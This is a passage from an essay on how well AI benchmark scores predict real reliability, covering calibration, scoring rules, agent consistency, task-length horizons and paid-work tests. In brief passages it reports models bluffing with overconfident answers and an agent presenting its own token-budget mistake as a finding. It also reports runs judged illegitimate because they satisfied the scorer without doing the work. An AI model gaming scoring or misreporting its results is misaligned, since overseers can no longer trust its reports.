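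A few months later, OpenAI's o3 had a calibration error of 34%, compared with 83% for o1. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether o3's confidence scores had become a better guide to its errors. When they replaced the scores with random numbers between 0 and 100, the calibration error was almost the same, at 36%. They also found no clear tendency for o3 to be right more often when it was more confident. The improvement came mostly from o3 no longer giving near-certain scores to everything, which lowers the calibration error on a test where most answers are wrong.

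The same researchers tried the models on GSM8K, the set of school-level problems, and the ranking reversed:

| | o1, Humanity's Last Exam | o1, GSM8K | o3, Humanity's Last Exam | o3, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8% | 96% | 20% | 97% |
| Average confidence | 93% | 100% | 55% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 83% | 4% | 34% | 24% |

o1 looks very well calibrated on GSM8K, but only because it was nearly always right there. Its confidence fell by just 7 points on an exam where its accuracy fell by 88.

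The wording of the request also mattered. When Han and colleagues asked the models to explain their confidence scores, o3's error on GSM8K dropped from 24% to 9%, although o3 didn't give the explanations.

Newer models have lower calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam, but the errors are still large. The table shows five models from the leaderboard that Phan and colleagues run with Scale AI, as of May 2026. The last column is our estimate of each model's error if its stated confidence had been 100% for every answer.

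| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 64% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the five, but its calibration error was almost as high as if it had claimed to be certain every time. Much of the improvement in calibration error since early 2025 comes from higher accuracy, which leaves less room for overconfidence, but some reflects better calibration. By November 2026, Phan and colleagues listed a model with an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20%, the lowest on the leaderboard. The most accurate model listed, at 54.8%, had a calibration error of 39%.

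The leaderboard describes the high early calibration errors, together with the low accuracy, as strong evidence of hallucination, meaning that the models made up plausible but false answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, object that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that makes up every answer and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while a model that is always right and states 0% has an error of 100%. No model on the leaderboard behaves like either of these extremes, but they show why testers should report accuracy, average confidence and discrimination along with calibration error.

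### Failed questions and wrong keys

Two features of Humanity's Last Exam make models look more overconfident than they are. The first is the difficulty filter. Suppose a model states 70% confidence on each of 1,000 submitted questions and gets 700 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. The filter removes the 700 questions the model answered correctly. On the remaining 300, the model was 70% confident and always wrong, so its calibration error is 70%.

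The effect is strongest for the models that did the filtering, and weaker for later models that don't make the same mistakes. It probably accounts for a good part of the early figures, but not all of them. Of the 70,000 logged attempts to submit a question, about 57,000 failed the filter. Even if o1 had answered all of those correctly, it would have been right on only a little over 80% of all submissions, which is still below its average confidence of 93% on the hardest ones.

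The second feature is that some answer keys are wrong, as several audits found. If a model answers ten questions correctly with 100% confidence and two of the keys are wrong, its measured accuracy is 80% and its measured calibration error is 20%, although its confidence was justified.

Zhai and colleagues measured calibration before and after they corrected the exam:

| Model | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected |
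|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 27% | 40% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 28% | 45% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70% | 28% | 56% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 45% | 56% | 49% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 47% | 73% | 63% |

On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell by 35 points and its accuracy rose by 38. For the other models, too, the two changes were within about three points of each other. This suggests that the models' confidence hardly changed and that calibration improved mostly because their answers were graded correctly. Calibration errors are still large, so faulty questions explain only part of the overconfidence.

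Zhai and colleagues also looked separately at questions with faulty wording. After the experts repaired them, each model's average confidence rose by between 2 and 11 points. The team suggests that low confidence could help auditors find faulty questions. It might help a little, but an average difference of a few points is too small to pick out individual questions. Low confidence also can't reveal a wrong answer key for a clearly worded question, because the model is never given the key.

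In September 2026 the exam's organisers released a new edition of HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they keep updating and had been cleaning up over the previous year. The cleanup should reduce the distortion from wrong answer keys. But the organisers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, which could raise calibration errors again, so results on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

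### Calibration on other tasks

A model that is well calibrated on one test may be poorly calibrated on another. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) measured how far several models' confidence exceeded their accuracy when they judged whether texts contained hallucinations. Among the models it calls decision models, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model for 15%.

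How closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy can vary by task. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy on a test of telling real portraits from AI-generated ones, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). But when it answered questions as an agent in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), it stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time.

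A model's confidence can fail entirely to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging which answer came from a 17-year-old. For five of them, higher confidence was either unrelated to being right or associated with being wrong. The models' average confidence levels differed widely and consistently, so a high score was better evidence of which model had given it than of whether the answer was right. The task is unusual and the models may have had little evidence to use, so we shouldn't assume that confidence in a mathematical answer is equally uninformative.

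*ConfidenceBench* found that nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics. As with o1 on GSM8K, this may only show that the questions were easy for them. A user with harder problems would need to test the model's calibration on problems of that difficulty.

A tester can ask the same question many times and use the share of attempts that agree as the confidence, instead of asking the model for a percentage. Han and colleagues note that this method was better calibrated on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but it could take 100 times as much computing, which they considered too much for hard reasoning problems. The method also gives 100% confidence to any mistake that the model repeats on every attempt.

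### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would earn 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that this is a main reason why models still bluff. In one example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

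They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50% the deduction is 1 point, and with 75% it is 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for the second case, but its formula gives 3.) The expected scores for answering are then:

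| Chance of being right | No deduction | 1 point off for an error | 3 points off for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

"I don't know" scores zero in every column. It is never the best choice when there is no deduction for wrong answers, but if a wrong answer loses 3 points, a model with 60% confidence in its answer scores higher on average by responding "I don't know".

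Some human exams have similar rules, including the AMC, the contests that American students take to qualify for the AIME. But when Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular language model benchmarks, they found that nine, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know".

Unless the prompt states the threshold, the model has no information about how cautious to be. Stating it also lets testers check calibration without asking the model for percentages. They can run the same questions with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, and see whether the model answers fewer questions as the threshold rises and gets a larger share of those right.

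### What happens when "I don't know" earns credit

Guessing raises a model's expected score under right-or-wrong scoring, and training experiments give some evidence that this is why models guess. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that scored admitting uncertainty as highly as a right answer. The model could have earned full reward by never answering, but it still attempted 72.5% of the questions on GPQA. Its accuracy on those it attempted was 60.9%, up from 49.4% before the training, when it rarely declined to answer.

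If the original model attempted every question, it would get about 49 out of 100 right and 51 wrong. The trained model would get 44 right and 28 wrong, and decline 28. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would therefore put the trained model five points behind, even though it is more dependable. With one point off for each error, the trained model would score 16 and the original about −1.

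*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar trade-off on mathematics problems. A moderate reward for declining to answer reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

However, changing how benchmarks score answers may not be enough to prevent overconfidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument about guessing but adds that overconfidence also comes from training models on people's ratings of their answers, because people often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

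Deductions also help only if the model's confidence is higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones. Suppose models A and B from the ten-question example lose 3 points for each wrong answer and answer only when their confidence is above 75%. Model B answers the seven questions it gets right and scores 7. Model A has 70% confidence in every answer, so it answers nothing and scores zero, even though it is perfectly calibrated.

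## Comparing exam scores with longer work

Many people want a model to carry out a research project, handle a customer's refund or build a whole program. These jobs can take hundreds of steps, and one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. In mathematics, high exam scores came before a wave of research results, but such scores have been a poorer guide to whether a model will finish a long job properly.

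### From contests to open problems

The mathematician Litt (2026) writes in *A beginning for mathematics* that models couldn't reliably add two numbers in 2023, reached gold-medal scores at the IMO in 2025, and were resolving major open questions on their own by September 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

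ArXivMath falls between a contest and open research. A language model turns results from new papers into questions with short answers, and checks that each question makes sense on its own and that earlier work doesn't give the answer away. A person then reviews the questions. The models being tested get no tools, since a web search could lead them to the paper. GPT-5.5 answered 74.1% of the 103 questions from early 2026 correctly, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. ArXivMath is still an exam, because someone has already found each answer and decided that the question was worth asking.

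Olympiad scores predict the order of the models on ArXivMath well, but they predict the gaps between them badly. Of the seven models whose scores on both tests appear earlier, only Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 change places. However, GPT-5.4 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 21 points on the 2026 USAMO and by less than one point on ArXivMath.

Open problems are a much harder test. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. One of the OpenAI papers proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis.

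OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved about 6% of them. That is extraordinary for problems nobody had solved, but it measures peak performance. A mathematician who chose one of the 4,000 at random would usually have got no solution. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000.

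The results also needed checking. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within days, although Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean.

The First Proof project had 30 mathematicians grade AI solutions to ten hard problems. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that solutions to seven of the ten got a passing grade "across four AI systems". A problem counts toward the seven if any of the four systems solved it, much as a problem counts as solved under pass@k if any attempt succeeds. A single system might have solved fewer than seven.

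### Why the sequence does not identify a cause

Research results followed contest results, but that doesn't show that the skills contests measure produced the research results. Developers changed many things between July 2025 and November 2026, including the models and the computing power behind them. Scores on many other tests also rose over that period, so almost any of them would seem to have predicted the research results.

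Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone also started trying them because of the 2025 IMO results. If more people try a model on more problems, they will solve more with it even if it stays the same. The contest results may therefore have contributed to the research results partly through publicity.

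METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, compared the pace of discovery in several fields in *Q* (2026) and found uneven progress. By August 2026 it had found a sharp rise in reports of software security flaws. For example, the maintainers of the program cURL disclosed nine flaws in all of 2025 and 36 in less than half of 2026.

In mathematics, METR found some acceleration but considered it hard to measure. AI had solved three problems from well-known lists that year, which METR called weak evidence. The October papers and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came later and make the case for acceleration much stronger.

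METR examined seven long-running records of progress in designing faster algorithms, including the time needed to train a small language model and the strength of the chess program Stockfish, and found no clear acceleration. This is surprising because such work also draws on mathematical skill and improvements are easy to check. METR suggests that people may have spent less on these problems, that the problems may be harder for models, or that companies may be keeping their discoveries secret. No one could have predicted from contest scores alone which fields would speed up.

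A model that leads in mathematics may not lead in other areas. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale and publishes separate figures for mathematics and software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

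A better test of whether contest scores predict research success would give several models the same open problems, budget and human help, and then compare the results with their earlier contest scores. Even that test would not explain why the scores did or did not predict success.

### Two years of agents on the same tasks

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether more capable models are also more reliable. They ran 15 models as agents, which could use tools and take a series of actions. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

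The agents worked on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 tasks require an agent to browse the web, handle files and combine several pieces of information. In τ-bench, an agent plays an airline's customer service representative, who talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

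| Part of reliability | How the researchers tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | They ran every task five times. | Outcomes still varied a lot, even for the newest models. |
| Robustness | They reworded each instruction five ways, made tools fail and changed data formats. | Most models coped well with failures and new formats, but many did worse after a rewording. |
| Predictability | They asked the agent how confident it was after each task. | Calibration improved noticeably. |
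| Safety | A model judge looked for broken rules and rated the harm. | The newest models broke far fewer rules. |

The robustness score is the share of tasks an agent completes when tools fail, divided by the share it completes normally. An agent that completes 80% of the tasks normally and 72% when tools fail scores 72 / 80, or 0.9. The ratio makes it possible to compare strong and weak agents, but an agent can have a high ratio and still complete few tasks.

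Overall, reliability rose only slightly in 24 months, much less than accuracy. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. On GAIA, the newest models were also no better than older ones at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures, and some were worse. Their average confidence was more trustworthy, but users still couldn't identify failures from a model's confidence in individual answers.

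Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task, so its runs differ more. Another possible reason is that a weak model can be very consistent by failing the same tasks every time.

The overall score gives an incomplete picture of progress. It is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and consistency is itself the average of how consistent the agent's outcomes, actions and computing use are across runs. Consistency of outcomes therefore makes up only a ninth of the total. An agent that always issues the right refund but checks the booking and the policy in a different order each time loses points, although the order makes no difference to the customer. Most models already scored close to the maximum on handling tool failures and new formats, so those parts of the score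 could hardly rise.

The separate results are more informative, and low outcome consistency is the most important of them. If an airline's AI agent approves the same refund request in three of five attempts, two customers with identical claims could get different answers, and the airline would have trouble explaining why.

The study has some important limits:

- It covers two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. Another scaffold might have made the same models more reliable.
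- The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more reliable than they would be in normal use. Reasoning models don't offer this setting, so the comparison may favour some of the older models on consistency.
- A language model judged whether the agents broke rules, and it can make mistakes too.

The study compares reliability with accuracy on the same agent tasks, not with olympiad or GPQA scores, so it doesn't directly measure how well exam scores predict reliability.

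### What the faulty tasks did to the results

To see how much benchmark errors matter, Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 airline tasks with results on the 26 clean ones. Accuracy was much higher on the clean tasks. Predictability and safety also improved for almost every agent, with the largest gains in calibration. As with the corrections to Humanity's Last Exam, agents looked less overconfident once their correct work was no longer marked wrong.

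Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve on the clean tasks. We would expect this, because when a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that gives the same correct answer five times is marked wrong five times, which counts as perfectly consistent. Bad tasks can therefore make models look less accurate and less well calibrated without making them look less consistent. Faulty answer keys alone are unlikely to explain the low consistency measured.

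### Whether better models make reliability tests unnecessary

One could object that reliability doesn't need to be measured separately, because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. A model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can accurately state 100% confidence every time.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of a perfect model but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. When two models make mistakes equally often, their failures can still differ in how predictable they are.

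A model's average score sets a lower and an upper limit on its consistency. For a given average, consistency is lowest when the model has the same chance of success on every task, and highest when it always completes some tasks and never completes the others.

| Average success | Possible outcome consistency | Possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.96 to 1 | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.64 to 1 | 0.43 to 0.90 |
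| 70% | 0.16 to 1 | 0.06 to 0.70 |

Measuring consistency separately adds little when a model averages 99%, but an average of 70% gives almost no indication of whether eight attempts in a row will succeed. The objection therefore holds for AIME, which the best models have nearly mastered, but not for most agent tasks.

A near-perfect average shows that a model is reliable, but only on tasks like those in the test. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on AIME, but its results could still vary widely when it handles refunds.

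Consistency matters more when nobody reviews the work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may still be a useful assistant, because a person can review its work. The same agent might be unacceptable if it worked alone.

### How errors build up over many steps

Suppose an agent has to complete 100 steps, has a 99% chance of getting each one right, and fails the whole job if it makes a single mistake. If the steps are independent, its chance of success is

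0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

If an agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each step right, and any mistake ruins the job, it will finish a 100-step job about 37% of the time. With a 99.9% chance per step, that rises to about 90%. These two agents would be hard to tell apart with an exam. On a 30-problem contest with the same success rates per problem, the weaker one would get a perfect score 74% of the time and the stronger one 97%. A difference that is hard to detect in a contest could therefore determine whether a model can do long jobs.

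Real errors aren't independent, however. They may cluster in a few jobs, for example because the agent misunderstood the request. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes in nine jobs out of ten and gets 10% of the steps wrong in the tenth. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it completes 90% of its jobs, rather than the 37% expected if errors were independent.

Checking can help even more. Suppose the agent checks each step, catches a share c of its errors and redoes the step until the check finds nothing wrong. If it makes an error with probability e on each try and the check never rejects a correct step, the chance that an error remains is

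e(1 − c) / (1 − ec).

With e at 1%, the results for 100 steps are:

| Share of errors caught | Chance of completing the job |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

An agent that makes mistakes but catches most of them can therefore complete more jobs than one that makes half as many and never checks. Halving the error rate to 0.5% without checking results in about 61% of jobs being completed. Ordinary exams mostly don't separate the ability to avoid mistakes from the ability to catch them, because they score only the final answer.

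How well a model recovers from a problem depends on whether it can detect it. In the experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, most agents coped well when tools failed. A failed tool usually returns an error message or no data, so the agent can detect the failure and try again or find another way.

A mistake in the agent's own plan gives no such warning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other language models. GPT-6 Astra allowed the models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Even if it had carried out every later step perfectly, its conclusion would still have been wrong.

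AI may have done so well in mathematics partly because proofs are easy to check. A model can check a proof line by line, and sometimes Lean can check it automatically. But ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, since faster algorithms are also easy to check and METR saw no clear acceleration there.

### Measuring how long a task a model can finish

METR also measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and security tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both refer to how long a person would need, not how long the model works.

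GPT-5's results on longer tasks also show that failures are not independent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. In six runs of each task that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, it would have succeeded all six times on fewer than 2% of the tasks.

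METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since 1,000 people could solve them separately. In the long tasks it has in mind, each step depends on earlier ones. For example, an engineer who fixes one fault in a complicated system may uncover another that makes sense only to someone who understands the first. A model could therefore do very well on hundreds of contest problems without ever having to manage a long project.

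For someone who wants to rely on a model, even 80% is low. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. An example with invented numbers shows how short they might be. METR's curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ),

where t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of two hours. Then b is about 0.77, and the curve reaches 99% at about two minutes. This doesn't mean that the model would fail 1% of real two-minute tasks, because METR can't test the curve that far. It does show that a headline figure of 12 hours is compatible with a very short task length for work that has to succeed almost every time.

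The measurements for current models are incomplete. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and notes that, as of October 2026, METR had published no 80% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. On its own page, METR lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models it hasn't measured, and warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, so tests of long work are running into the same problem as AIME.

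Some recorded successes are also not real. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs counted as successes to be illegitimate. In such cases, the model may have satisfied the scoring program without doing the work. If 50 of 100 runs passed and 16% of those were illegitimate, the real success rate would be 42%.

### How exam leaders do at paid work

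Professional work gives a more direct comparison, though it usually tests many skills at once. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web design. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and a project counts as automated only if they find the AI's version at least as good.

When the index came out, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Better scaffolds may account for some of this rapid progress.

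GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO but failed to match the professional on almost 94% of these projects. This shows that olympiad skill doesn't carry over to many kinds of paid work. It doesn't measure unreliability, because a model that can't edit video well will fail every video project, however consistent it is. Repeated runs would be needed to tell whether the failures are consistent.

Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, such as coding, analysing data, designing graphics and planning research. These tasks use abilities closer to those that technical exams measure. Hong and colleagues used a list of requirements for each task and graded the results by the standards they use for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

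By contrast, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The 33-point gap has no exact meaning because the two percentages measure different things. But Epoch AI would have rejected the model's work or sent it back for changes on every work task, so a near-perfect score on research-level mathematics didn't mean that the model could do even a research organisation's routine work unaided.

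A model can easily average 65% without producing any acceptable work. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each one independently 65% of the time, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. At 90% per requirement, it would meet all ten about 35% of the time. Partial work can still save an employee time, but someone has to find and fix what is wrong with it.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgement. They could suggest promising research ideas, for example, but had more trouble turning them into workable experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a crowded chart even when given many examples of Epoch AI's style, while a human designer made a simple one. Exam questions with a single right answer mostly don't test this kind of judgement.

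Newer models hadn't closed the gap by November 2026. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch AI's combined scale, met the employee standard.

These results come from one organisation, and its choice of tasks affects them. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI removes each task once models can do it, models will keep failing the test however much of the work they have taken over.
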